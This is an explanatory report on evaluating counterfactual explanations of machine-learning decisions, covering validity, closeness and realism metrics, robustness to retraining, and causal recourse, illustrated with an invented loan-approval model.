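# Validity, closeness and realism: how counterfactual explanations are judged and measured

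## What is a counterfactual explanation, and why these three criteria?

A counterfactual explanation describes how an input to a machine-learning model would have to differ for the model to give a different output. It is a method in explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to make models' decisions understandable to people, and it usually explains a single decision rather than the model as a whole. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year and tells them it would have approved the loan if they had earned £45,000.

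The changed input, here the same person with the higher income, is the counterfactual. Almost any decision has many counterfactuals. An income of £46,000 would presumably also change the decision, and so would £450,000, so choosing among them requires a standard. Researchers mostly use three criteria. The counterfactual should produce the desired decision (validity), differ little from the original input (closeness), and be an input that could occur (realism).

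### A loan decided by subtraction

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, such as "approve" and "refuse". Each input is a list of features, the recorded properties on which the decision can depend. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020), a review of 39 papers, uses the example of a mortgage applicant with four features: income, credit score, education and age. Engineers fit the classifier to training data, which are past inputs whose classes they already know. The fitted model divides the space of possible inputs into regions, and the border between them is the decision boundary. The target class is the class the counterfactual is meant to reach, on the other side of that boundary.

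In this invented example, a lender's model uses two features, income and debts, both in thousands of dollars. It approves a loan when income minus debts is at least 30. The model refuses an applicant with an income of 32 and debts of 10, written (32, 10), because the difference is 22. The decision boundary is the line on which income minus debts equals 30, and the target class is "approve". Five past applicants who were approved stand in for the training data: (42, 11), (45, 12), (48, 14), (50, 16) and (55, 12).

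Here are three candidates for the counterfactual.

| | Income | Debts | Income minus debts | Change from the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 32 | 10 | 22 | none |
| A | 40 | 10 | 30 | income up 8 |
| B | 36 | 6 | 30 | income up 4, debts down 4 |
| C | 55 | 12 | 43 | income up 23, debts up 2 |

The model approves all three. A and B are calculated points exactly on the boundary, and C is a real person, the last of the five past applicants.

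### Wachter's formulation

Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations that a layperson could use without understanding a model's internals. Even the small neural network in one of their experiments had 941 weights, and a list of them would not help a refused customer. So they asked which outside facts the decision depended on, instead of trying to explain the model's internals.

They turned that question into a search. Let x be the original input, x′ a candidate counterfactual, f(x′) the model's output for that candidate, and y′ the output that somebody wants. The search looks for the x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

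λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is a loss for missing the desired output. It is zero when the candidate hits the target and grows with the square of the miss. The second term, d, is a penalty for distance from the original input. The weight λ multiplies the loss, so raising it gives more priority to hitting the target and less to staying close to the original input. The full expression also takes the maximum over λ, which makes the penalty for any miss infinite. In practice, Wachter and colleagues solve for x′, raise λ, solve again, and stop once the output is near enough to the target. Because the search can get stuck in a poor solution, they start it from several random points, and they suggest offering the resulting solutions together as a varied set.

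The loan example shows how the weight λ affects the result. Take income minus debts as the model's output and 30 as the target, let only income change, and measure distance in thousands of dollars. If income rises by t, the sum to minimize is λ(8 − t)² + t, which is smallest at t = 8 − 1/(2λ), or at zero when that figure is negative. With λ at 0.05, the best choice is to leave income unchanged. At 0.1, the search raises income by 3, to 35, which is still too low for approval. At 1 it reaches 39.5, and at 10 it reaches 39.95, fifty dollars short of candidate A. Income always stops short of the target because the last few dollars would add more to the distance term than they would take off the weighted miss. Somebody therefore has to decide how close is close enough, or aim slightly past the boundary.

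The idea of looking for the smallest change comes from philosophy. In his 1973 book *Counterfactuals*, David Lewis proposed that a sentence of the form "if A had been the case, C would have been" is true, roughly, if C holds in the possible worlds closest to ours in which A holds. Wachter and colleagues use the phrase "closest possible world" for the smallest change that yields the desired outcome, but they consider their procedure closer to that of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which sets a variable directly to a new value. They also decline to say which measure of distance between worlds is right, noting that philosophers have never agreed on one.

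They also borrow from the theory of knowledge. Their template is "If q were false, S would not believe p", where S is the believer. In one of their examples, S trusts a person more because that person is a Capricorn. Being a Capricorn explains S's belief, even though it has no bearing on anyone's honesty. A counterfactual explanation of a classifier likewise describes what the output depends on, which may have little to do with what causes people to repay loans.

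### Why the law has an interest

The proposal was a response to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation of automated decisions, but that companies could still offer counterfactuals without disclosing how their systems worked. They named three aims that an explanation might serve for the person affected: to understand the decision, to contest it, and to learn what to change to get a better result next time.

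Their account of the law is now out of date. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union on its ruling in case C-203/22, describes how a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the judgment, the information the firm later gave her, including her score, showed very good credit standing, although its actual profiling had led to her being treated as unable to pay. In that February 2025 judgment, the Court found in the GDPR "a genuine right to an explanation" of such decisions, and held that its main purpose is to let people express their view and contest the outcome. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies the right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

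To comply, the controller, which is the organisation responsible for the data processing, must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. The Court added that it could be appropriate to tell her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This would be a counterfactual explanation, though the Court does not call it one. The Court suggests it but does not require it, and the press release gives no rule for choosing the variation. A lender who told the refused applicant only about candidate C would also be describing a variation, but it would be of very little use to her.

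National courts are now working out the details. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the court had rejected a general plea of trade secrecy by SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, and that SCHUFA must explain how it weighs each type of data. An applicant who learns from these weights that debts count heavily can still have no idea how much less debt would have been enough, which is what a counterfactual would show.

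### Why two criteria are not enough

Wachter's sum includes validity and closeness but not realism, and this omission caused problems in the paper's first experiment. Wachter and colleagues trained a network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then searched for the changes that would give each student an average prediction. The data coded race as 0 or 1, but the search returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0. When they restricted race to 0 or 1, the search returned an earlier grade average of −1.6 for a student whose real average was 3.7, and 8.4 for one with 2.7. Rescaling the distance brought the grades back into a sensible range, but the formula doesn't guarantee this, because a model computes an output for any numbers it receives. For example, the invented lender's rule would approve an applicant with an income of 29 and debts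 of −1.

In *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) give a commercial example of the problem: it makes no sense for a bank to tell a customer that it refused him credit because he needs to earn a negative amount of money. Less obvious cases combine values that are possible separately but not together. Verma and colleagues point out that nobody acquires a new degree without also getting older, so a counterfactual that adds the degree but leaves age unchanged describes a change nobody could make. They picture the training data as a band in the space of inputs. The shortest path from a refused applicant across the decision boundary may end outside the band, while a somewhat longer path ends inside it. To address this, they add another penalty to Wachter's sum for counterfactuals that are far from the data.

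The problem is worse with images, because a photograph has so many pixels that a change too small to see can alter the classifier's output. An input altered slightly so that the model misclassifies it is called an adversarial example. Attack algorithms search for the smallest change that flips the label, and Wachter and colleagues call the result "a counterfactual by a different name". It is valid and extremely close to the original, but nearly useless as an explanation, because the viewer sees two identical pictures with different labels. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, observe that applying Wachter's procedure directly to pixels produces such examples, and that many later methods therefore use image generators to keep the search among realistic pictures. Wachter and colleagues had already warned that it matters at least as much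 for a counterfactual to come from a "possible world" as to be close to the original.

Realism therefore has to be a separate criterion, and validity and closeness are just as necessary. Without validity, the refused applicant could be left unchanged at (32, 10). That input is fully realistic and at distance zero from the original, but the model still refuses it, and the search stayed there when λ was too small. Candidate C is valid, and it is realistic because the person exists, but it is too far from the original. It would have the applicant raise income by 23 when 8 is enough, and take on 2 more in debt, which counts against approval. Any real member of the target class is valid and realistic, so a method that ignored closeness could give every refused applicant the same counterfactual.

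*Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) states the three criteria for images. Its method turns a photograph of one class into a similar photograph of another using a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from noise and removes it step by step. Validity requires the classifier to assign high probability to the target class. Realism requires the counterfactual to be as near as possible to a natural image. Closeness, which the paper calls "minimality/closeness", requires the smallest semantic change that alters the class, for instance changing the animal but not the background.

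That list differs from the 2017 version in two ways. Augustin and colleagues want a confident classification, whereas Wachter's search stops at whatever output the user asked for, and candidates A and B only just cross the decision threshold. The word "semantic" also changes what counts as a small difference. Faint noise over the whole picture is small when measured by adding up the pixel changes, but it alters nothing that a person would recognise as a property of the object. Closeness in their sense means the least change among images that are already valid and realistic, so the three requirements are less independent than a numbered list suggests.

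Nor do these three exhaust what people ask of counterfactuals. Diversity means that a set of counterfactuals offers differing routes to the target class. Actionability means that the person concerned could make the change. Robustness, which some authors call stability, means that similar inputs receive similar explanations. Whether a given criterion is desirable can depend on the purpose. In the law school experiment, the final counterfactuals for the two black students in the sample combined a different exam score with being white. No student can act on that, and Verma and colleagues hold that a recommended counterfactual should never alter such a feature. For someone who wants to contest the decision, however, it is the most useful sentence the search could have produced, because it shows that the prediction depended on race. (The absence of race from a counterfactual would have proved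 nothing, since each one reveals only some of the things a decision depends on.)

### One word for two distances

The same criteria appear across the literature under different names. *CEL* (2026), a software library and benchmark for comparing counterfactual methods, uses the headings validity, proximity, sparsity and plausibility. Proximity is distance from the original input and sparsity concerns how many features have changed, so together they cover closeness. Plausibility means realism. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) uses "closeness" as the general term for nearness to the original, and treats sparsity and proximity as two ways of defining it.

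Many researchers measure realism by the distance from the counterfactual to the training data, reasoning that an input with near neighbours among real cases could probably occur. Some of them call this distance "closeness", which causes confusion. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) use "closeness" for the average distance from the counterfactual to its five nearest neighbours in the training data, and "proximity" for its distance to the original input. Laugel and colleagues use "proximity" for a measure of how near the counterfactual lies to real data of its own class, so the word means what this report calls closeness in the first paper and realism in the second.

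| Work | Distance from the original input | Resemblance to real inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | distance to the "closest possible world" | coming from a "possible world" |
| Laugel and colleagues | distance, with no special name | proximity |
| Verma and colleagues | distance, sparsity | data manifold closeness |
| Augustin and colleagues | minimality/closeness | realism |
| Jeanneret and colleagues | sparsity and proximity | realism |
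| Liedeker and colleagues | proximity, sparsity | closeness |
| *CEL* | proximity, sparsity | plausibility |

"Plausibility" has a complication of its own, because what users find plausible may differ from what lies near the data.

Confusing the two distances matters because they can rank the same candidates in opposite orders. Candidate C matches a past applicant exactly, so its distance to the nearest member of the lender's files is zero, the best possible score, but it is the farthest of the three from the person who asked for the loan. Readers have to check the formula behind a column headed "closeness" in a table of results. The column measures closeness if the formula includes the original input, and realism if it compares the counterfactual only with the training data.

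## How is validity measured?

To measure the validity of a generation method, which is the algorithm that searches for counterfactuals, researchers run it on many inputs and report the fraction of counterfactuals that land in the target class. Let f be the explained model, x′ the counterfactual for an input x, y′ the target class and n the number of counterfactuals. Then

validity = (1/n) · Σ 1[f(x′) = y′]

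where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Candidates A, B and C from the loan example each score 1.

Validity figures from different papers are often not comparable, even though the formula is simple. Some researchers define success differently, and some leave out the inputs for which the method found no counterfactual. Researchers also have to choose what to check the counterfactuals against, because the explained model may be wrong, or may no longer be in use by the time somebody acts on the explanation.

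### Any change of class, or the intended one

Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023) call the formula above "target accuracy" in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) calls much the same quantity the "flip ratio". The similarly named "label flip score" in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (2024) is a different measure, which counts any change of class, f(x′) ≠ f(x), as a success.

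When a classifier has only two classes, such as "refuse" and "approve", any change of label reaches the target class. With ten digits, a method may try to turn a 7 into a 9 but produce an image that the classifier labels a 4, so the label changes without reaching the target.

A reader can't always tell from the name or the description which version of validity a paper used. Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, define "target class validity" in words as the percentage of counterfactuals that the classifier assigns to the target class. But their formula counts every case in which f(x) ≠ f(x′), so it would accept the 4. Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, also describe validity as classification into the desired class, but their formula accepts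 any change of class.

A validity score can be much higher if it counts every counterfactual that leaves its original class rather than only those that reach the target class. For one of the image classifiers that Väth and colleagues tested, practically every counterfactual left its original class, but only 45% reached the target class.

### A verdict or a probability

Most classifiers compute a probability for each class before they give a label, and a yes-or-no validity score discards those probabilities. Kinjo (2026), in *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations*, uses them to measure "achieved loss", the same kind of penalty for missing the desired output that Wachter's search minimizes. For a two-class decision, the loss is the cross-entropy, which for a single counterfactual is minus the natural logarithm of the target class's probability. Target-class probabilities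 of 0.49, 0.51 and 0.99 give losses of 0.71, 0.67 and 0.01.

When validity is scored by the model's predicted probability of the desired outcome, a counterfactual just short of the decision boundary scores nearly as well as one just past it, and both score much worse than one with a probability near 1. But with a cut-off of 0.5, a loan applicant is refused at a probability of 0.49 and accepted at 0.51. Averaging the probabilities can also hide failures. A mean of 0.6 could come from ten valid counterfactuals at 0.6, or from six valid ones at 1 and four invalid ones at 0.

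A validity test can give a yes-or-no verdict and still require confidence. *CONFEX* (Bilkhoo, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) does this with conformal prediction, which uses held-out cases to turn a model's output into a set of labels that contains the true label with a chosen probability, say 90%. The method accepts a candidate only when that set contains the target class and nothing else. Every candidate that passes is also valid in the ordinary sense, but some ordinary valid counterfactuals fail because the model's label for them is too uncertain.

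In regression, the model predicts a number, so there is no class to flip. Kinjo uses the squared difference between the prediction and a target value. This suits a target that is an exact value but misleads when the target is a minimum, as in the loan example, where income minus debts must reach 30. With λ at 10, Wachter's search stopped at an income of 39.95, so income minus debts was 29.95. The squared error is only 0.0025, but the lender refuses the loan. The lender approves Candidate C, which comes to 43, although its squared error is 169. Kinjo also counts successes, meaning cases in which the loss is below a tolerance, but then somebody has to choose the tolerance.

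### Counting the failures

A generation method can fail by returning a candidate that still gets the unwanted prediction, or by returning nothing because the search ran out of time or no input satisfied its constraints. If a method returns valid counterfactuals for 60 of 100 inputs and nothing for the other 40, its validity is 100% when measured over the counterfactuals it returned, but 60% when measured over all inputs.

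The second figure is the method's coverage, the share of inputs for which it finds a valid counterfactual. Papers also differ in how they use this term. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) uses "coverage" for the share of inputs that receive any changed candidate, valid or not, and "base validity" for the share of those candidates that are valid for the explained model. Multiplying the two gives coverage as first defined here.

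Failures also distort every other column in a table of results. Suppose that two methods try to explain the same 100 refusals.

| | Inputs solved | Mean distance, all solved inputs | Mean distance, the 60 that both solve | Mean distance, the other 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method X | 60 | 1.0 | 1.0 | none found |
| Method Y | 100 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 2.15 |

X produces closer counterfactuals on average, but Y's are closer on the 60 inputs that both methods solve. Y's overall average distance is higher only because it includes 40 difficult cases that X did not solve, where the nearest acceptable change may well be large.

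Comparing the methods on the shared inputs fixes this table but ignores the 40 hard cases. With ten methods, the inputs that all ten solve may be few and unusually easy, and adding an eleventh can change the results of the first ten. Another remedy is to assign a fixed distance p to each failure. X's average then becomes 0.6 + 0.4p, which equals Y's 1.4 when p is 2. X wins only when p is below 2, so the person who sets p decides the ranking. Reporting coverage alongside the distance on shared inputs is safer.

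Bilkhoo and colleagues handle failures more explicitly than most. They report separately how often a method produced no counterfactual and how often it produced an invalid one, flag any method with validity below 90%, and exclude invalid counterfactuals from all other measures. At its strictest settings, their own method failed on every input for one of the models, so those rows of the results table have no numbers.

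Even so, in Bilkhoo and colleagues' results on German Credit, a standard set of loan records, three methods have smaller average distances than a baseline that solves the search exactly, although no valid counterfactual for the same input can be closer than the one the baseline finds. The baseline averages 1.69. Wachter's method averages 0.40, with a validity of 84%; ECCCo, which adds penalties for uncertain and unrealistic results, averages 0.94, with 79%; and FeatureTweak, a method for models built from decision trees, averages 0.57, with 52%. Bilkhoo and colleagues attribute the smaller distances to the three methods' failure to find valid counterfactuals for some inputs, as with method X.

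That is probably not the whole explanation for Wachter's method. If it solved 84 of 100 inputs at an average distance of 0.40, the exact baseline must average 0.40 or less on the same 84, and the remaining 16 would have to average about 8.5 to bring its overall mean up to 1.69. Bilkhoo and colleagues also note that their baseline always keeps categories correctly encoded, unlike some of the competing methods for trees, and that this makes its distances longer. A method that can move someone three-tenths of the way from one category to another, as Wachter's first experiment did with race, can take shorter steps. So excluding invalid results does not guarantee a fair comparison if the methods differ in which inputs they allow.

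### A second model's verdict

Adversarial examples pass the basic validity test, so Hvilshøj and colleagues proposed to catch them with an oracle, a second classifier that checks the counterfactual's label. They assume that tiny adversarial changes exploit quirks of one model, so a change that fools f will usually not fool an independently trained model o. If o also predicts the target class, the change is more likely to be meaningful.

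There are at least three ways to score a counterfactual using the oracle's prediction. The simplest is agreement between the two models, 1[f(x′) = o(x′)]. The second is the oracle's target rate, the average of 1[o(x′) = y′], which ignores f. The third multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to the target class. The invented examples below involve two classifiers that distinguish only sevens from nines, and a method that tries to turn a seven into a nine.

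| Case | f's probability of "nine" | o's probability of "nine" | Agreement | Oracle says target | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing nine | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 0.86 |
| Adversarial example | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Still a seven | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Only the oracle sees a nine | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |

The third row shows the problem with measuring agreement. The method has failed and neither model assigns the target class, but the score is 1 because the two models agree. A method that returned every input unchanged could therefore score very well. If each model labels 95% of the original images correctly, both are right on at least 90% of them, so the agreement score would be at least 90%.

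Hvilshøj and colleagues describe their oracle score as the percentage of counterfactuals that both models assign to the target class, but their formula only measures how often the two models agree. This discrepancy has a limited effect in their own experiments because they compute the score only on counterfactuals that have already changed class. When there are two classes, agreement on those cases means that both models assign the target class. Agreement no longer guarantees this when the formula is applied to everything a method returned. Väth and colleagues, who define the score over all the generated images, conclude that it is "not fit for purpose" and recommend measuring how often the oracle assigns the target class instead.

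That rate has the opposite weakness, as the table's last row shows. When Väth and colleagues tried to explain a network with random weights, the network classified none of the counterfactuals as the target class, while the oracles classified roughly 20% of them that way. The generation method was partly guided by another, well-trained classifier, and the oracle results reflected what that classifier had learned. Väth and colleagues therefore report the rate together with target accuracy.

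Two separate averages still don't give the share of counterfactuals that both f and o accept. If each accepts 60%, that share could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. To measure it, the two verdicts have to be combined for each counterfactual before averaging. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) does this with a rate that counts a flip only if an independently trained classifier reproduces it.

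The product of the two models' probabilities for the target class is a graded version of the same idea. It is close to zero if either model gives the target a very low probability, which addresses both weaknesses above, but it does not distinguish well between cases near the middle. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.6 give 0.36, and both models classify the counterfactual as the target. Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.38 also give 0.36 after rounding, but the oracle does not classify it as the target.

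For regression, *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) measures the average gap between the explained model's predictions on the counterfactuals and those of a second model with the same architecture, and treats a small gap as a good sign. Two regressors will usually agree about an unchanged photograph too, so a small gap is weak evidence of validity unless there is also evidence that the prediction moved towards its target.

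Any oracle score depends on the choice of oracle. In *Causal Generative Explainers using Counterfactual Inference* (2024), the oracle differs from the explained classifier only in its random initialisation, so the two could easily make the same mistakes. Using several oracles is more reassuring. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) re-scored its images with six public evaluators of varying quality, and all six ranked the methods in the same order.

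The relevance of the oracle's classification depends on the explanation's purpose. The refused applicant wants a loan from this lender, so if the lender's model approves the application, it doesn't matter that a second model rejects it. A low oracle score is also not necessarily the fault of the generation method. Väth and colleagues interpreted the low scores in their study as evidence that most of the classifiers relied on features with little real bearing on the class, which a user would want to know.

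### When the model changes

People need time to act on a counterfactual, and the lender may retrain its model in the meantime. Suppose the new model requires income minus debts to be at least 31 instead of 30. Candidates A and B both come to exactly 30, so they now fail, while C, at 43, still passes. An applicant who did exactly what A described would be refused again.

In their survey *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024) call a counterfactual's ability to stay valid after such an update robustness against model changes. This differs from robustness in the sense of giving similar people similar explanations. They also describe two other kinds. Robustness against model multiplicity matters when several equally accurate models exist for the same task, because a counterfactual that works for one may fail for another. Robustness against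 noisy execution matters when the person doesn't hit the recommended values exactly. Candidate A does badly on noisy execution as well, since an income of 39.9 instead of 40 is not enough.

The usual measure is validity after retraining, the percentage of counterfactuals that are still valid under the updated model. Kostrzewa and Zięba write it as a probability. Let Q be a distribution over the models that might replace the current one. Then

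robustness of x′ = the probability that f(x′) = y′ when f is drawn from Q

If next year's threshold is equally likely to be 28, 29, 30, 31 or 32, candidate A has a robustness of 60%. Raising income to 41 instead of 40 gives 80%, and 42 gives 100%. Candidate C also scores 100% but requires a far larger change, so beyond a certain point extra distance adds no robustness. All of these figures depend on Q. If the possible thresholds had run from 26 to 30, candidate A would also have scored 100%.

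A large margin is easy to define for a straight boundary, but the boundary of a neural network can bend sharply. Jiang and colleagues report that for complex models a high score for the target class may not be enough. Some methods therefore also require high scores, with little variation, at the points around the counterfactual. Other methods certify that a counterfactual stays valid for every model whose parameters differ from the current ones by no more than a fixed amount. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes an approach for random forests that treats validity as a probabilistic guarantee over the randomness of retraining.

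Until recently, each method's inventors had mostly tested it against model changes they chose themselves. Kostrzewa and Zięba ran the same tests on six robust methods and two ordinary ones, using four tabular data sets and five neural networks per data set. For each network they built 200 altered versions, 25 for each of eight kinds of change, such as deleting data, retraining on a resampled data set, or retraining from a different random start. They generated each counterfactual once, using the original network, and then checked it against the altered versions.

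Whether counterfactuals stayed valid depended heavily on how the network changed. APΔS, a method that guards against small random changes to the network's parameters, kept 94% of its counterfactuals valid under such changes on a breast cancer data set. When Kostrzewa and Zięba retrained the same network on the same data from a new random start, only 11% stayed valid. On average, small parameter changes altered 0.95% of the networks' predictions, compared with 4.57% for a new random start and 4.92% for resampled data. The certificates are correct, but they cover only the mildest kind of update in the benchmark, so they give little assurance to a lender that retrains from scratch.

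These are the results on HELOC, a set of home-equity credit applications, averaged over all eight kinds of change.

| Method | How it chooses a counterfactual | Still valid after the change | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | small change, no protection | 52.1% | 0.435 |
| APΔS | survives sampled parameter changes | 94.7% | 0.363 |
| Nearest neighbour | a similar real case from the target class | 83.1% | 0.858 |
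| BetaRCE | survives a sample of retrained models | 97.8% | 0.920 |
| RobX, balanced | near a real case with stable predictions | 100.0% | 0.959 |
| RobX, strict | the same, with a higher stability threshold | 100.0% | 1.367 |

Nearly half of the counterfactuals from Wachter's method stop working. The most reliable methods require changes more than twice as large, as the loan example suggests. But the size of the change is only loosely related to robustness. The nearest-neighbour method makes changes almost as large as BetaRCE's and is much less robust, while APΔS beats Wachter's method on both measures here, although its overall robustness on the breast cancer data was only 58.5%. The strict version of RobX makes larger changes to gain a margin that these tests never required.

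Robustness figures can also leave out failures. On a wine quality data set, a method called ROAR-LIME has a robustness of 93.1%, but that figure covers only the counterfactuals that were valid to begin with, which made up 72.8% of the candidates. Kostrzewa and Zięba define end-to-end robustness as the share of inputs with a candidate, multiplied by the share of candidates that are valid and the share of valid candidates that are robust. For ROAR-LIME this is 1.00 × 0.728 × 0.931, or 67.8%. This is the figure that matters to someone asking for advice, and it puts ROAR-LIME below the nearest-neighbour method.

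The benchmark covers only neural networks on two-class problems with numeric features, so RobX's near-perfect results may not carry over to other settings. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) points out that RobX relies on well-calibrated classifier probabilities and needs tuning for each data set. It also points out that BetaRCE has to query a whole ensemble of models for every candidate, and that the methods with formal guarantees work only for particular families of models.

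The explanations can themselves cause the model to change. If many applicants follow the same advice, the lender's next batch of training data will include them, and the updated model may treat the features they changed as weaker predictors of repayment. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) defines a recommendation method as performatively valid if everyone whose changes get them accepted by the original model would also be accepted by the updated one, whatever share of the new training data comes from people who acted on the advice. Whether a method can achieve this depends largely on whether its advice changes anything besides the prediction.

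### Approval without improvement

Candidate B requires the applicant to raise income by 4 and cut debts by 4. The applicant could pay off the debts or move them to a relative who reports nothing to credit bureaus. The lender's model receives the same two numbers, (36, 6), and approves the applicant in both cases, even though hiding a debt does not improve the applicant's ability to repay.

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) calls an action "improvement" if it causes a positive change in the real outcome, and "gaming" if it changes the prediction but not the outcome. A validity score cannot distinguish the two because it depends only on the changed input, not on how the person changed it.

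König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, give the example of a hospital that uses a model to predict which visitors are likely to have Covid. Symptoms are good predictors of infection, so a coughing visitor may receive a counterfactual explanation saying that they would be admitted if they had no cough. The visitor could then take cough drops and be admitted while still infected. Making the model rely less on symptoms would reduce its accuracy, since symptoms are informative as long as nobody manipulates them, so König and colleagues prefer to change the recommendation.

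Their method looks for the cheapest action a that makes the following probability high enough:

γ(a) = P(Y = 1 after the action | do(a), x)

Y is the real outcome, with 1 as the good result, and x is what is known about the person beforehand. do(a) means that the person sets some features to new values, which is different from observing people who already have those values. For example, hospital visitors without a cough are less likely to be infected, but suppressing a cough does not cure the infection. Only changing a cause of the outcome can raise γ, so the search can ignore symptoms and consider actions such as vaccination.

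Computing γ for one individual requires a full causal model, with equations for how each feature depends on the others. If only the direction of the causal links is known, König and colleagues instead estimate the effect for a group of people who match the individual on the features that the action doesn't affect. This estimate assumes that no hidden factor influences several variables.

König and colleagues do not require the current model to accept a person who follows the recommendation. That requirement is redundant if improvement already leads to acceptance, and otherwise it would rule out advice that helps people improve, only because the model would still reject them. A recommendation can therefore be invalid by the basic formula and still be good advice. To keep people who improve from being rejected, they use the same causal knowledge to design a predictor that stays accurate after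 people have acted.

They also have a practical argument against advice that only gets people approved. A lender that promises to honour such advice commits itself to wrong decisions, but without that promise people may end up worse off, because they can spend money and effort on a change that the next model ignores. In the hospital example, a model refitted on data from visitors who had treated their symptoms would accept the treatment only from the small percentage who were already vaccinated. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) describes the same sequence in credit scoring. Applicants open dummy credit card accounts to raise their scores, the model becomes less accurate, and after retraining the advice stops working.

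The method's weakness is that it relies on causal knowledge. König and colleagues show that it leads to both improvement and acceptance when that knowledge is correct, but they use synthetic and semi-synthetic data, where they can check it against the true causes. A lender can rarely do this, and it observes repayment only for the people to whom it lends.

Improvement also does not suit every purpose. A visitor who wants to contest the hospital's rule needs to know that the rule relied on a cough, so in that case validity should be measured by the output of the model in use.

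## How is closeness measured?

Candidates A and B from the loan example are both valid. A raises income by 8, while B raises income by 4 and cuts debts by 4, so the changes add up to 8 in each. Which is closer to the applicant depends on the formula that turns those changes into a distance.

For tables of data, the most widely used formulas are the Lp norms, according to *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026). They differ mainly in how heavily they count large changes. (Images and text need other distances, based on perception or on the number of edits.)

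### Four ways to add up the changes

Let δₖ be the value of feature k in the counterfactual minus its value in the original input, and let abs(δₖ) be the absolute value of this change.

| Measure | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, number of features changed | count of k with δₖ ≠ 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| L1, summed change (Manhattan distance) | Σ abs(δₖ) | 8 | 8 | 25 |
| L2, Euclidean distance | √(Σ δₖ²) | 8 | 5.7 | 23.1 |
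| L-infinity, largest single change | max abs(δₖ) | 8 | 4 | 23 |

L0 measures sparsity, and A scores best on it because A does not change debts. Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2022), in *NICE*, trace the preference for sparse counterfactuals to psychological findings that people can process only five to nine pieces of information at once. They also criticize L0 for counting a $200 raise and a $10,000 raise alike as one change. L0 likewise gives B and C the same score, although C is at least three times as far away on the other measures.

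*CEL*, like Sokol and colleagues, divides the number of changed features by the total number of features. B scores 1.0 because it changes both features that the lender records. Changing two of the 23 features in HELOC, the home-equity data set, would score 0.09, so sparsity figures from different data sets are not comparable.

L1 treats one change of 8 and two changes of 4 as equal. L2 squares each change before adding, so large changes count for more, and it prefers B. *Actionable Recourse in Competitive Environments* (2026) uses half the squared L2 distance as the burden on a rejected candidate, on the intuition that effort grows disproportionately as changes get larger. It also derives the cheapest action for a model that adds up weighted features, as the invented lender's model does. If the applicant falls short of the threshold by Δ and w is the list of weights, the best change is

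δ = Δ · w / ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Here Δ is 8 and the weights are 1 for income and −1 for debts, so the formula gives +4 and −4, which is candidate B. The burden is Δ²/(2‖w‖²), or 16. It would be four times as large for an applicant twice as far from approval, whereas L1 would only double.

A small change in weighting breaks the tie between A and B under L1. If each unit of debt counted as 1.1 instead of 1, changing only income would give the smallest L1 distance. The smallest L2 distance would still come from changing both, with income up by about 4.4 and debts down by about 3.6. L1 is therefore a common compromise for researchers who want few changes but also care how large they are.

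L-infinity distance counts only the largest change, so a counterfactual that alters twenty features by 4 each is no farther away than B, whose largest change is also 4. This makes it a poor measure of total work, but it can be a reasonable measure of waiting time. If each unit of change takes a month and the changes can happen at the same time, B takes four months and A, whose largest change is 8, takes eight.

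### Choosing a scale

Adding income to debts is easy when both are in thousands of dollars. If the lender recorded income in dollars and debts in thousands, A would be at an L1 distance of 8,000 and B at 4,004. And no unit conversion makes income comparable with years of employment. So researchers usually divide each change by a number sₖ that describes how much the feature varies in the training data:

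d = Σ |δₖ| / sₖ

The usual choices for sₖ are the range (highest value minus lowest), the standard deviation, and the median absolute deviation, or MAD. The MAD is the median distance between a feature's values and their median. The five approved applicants had incomes of 42, 45, 48, 50 and 55, which gives a range of 13, a standard deviation of about 4.4 and a MAD of 3.

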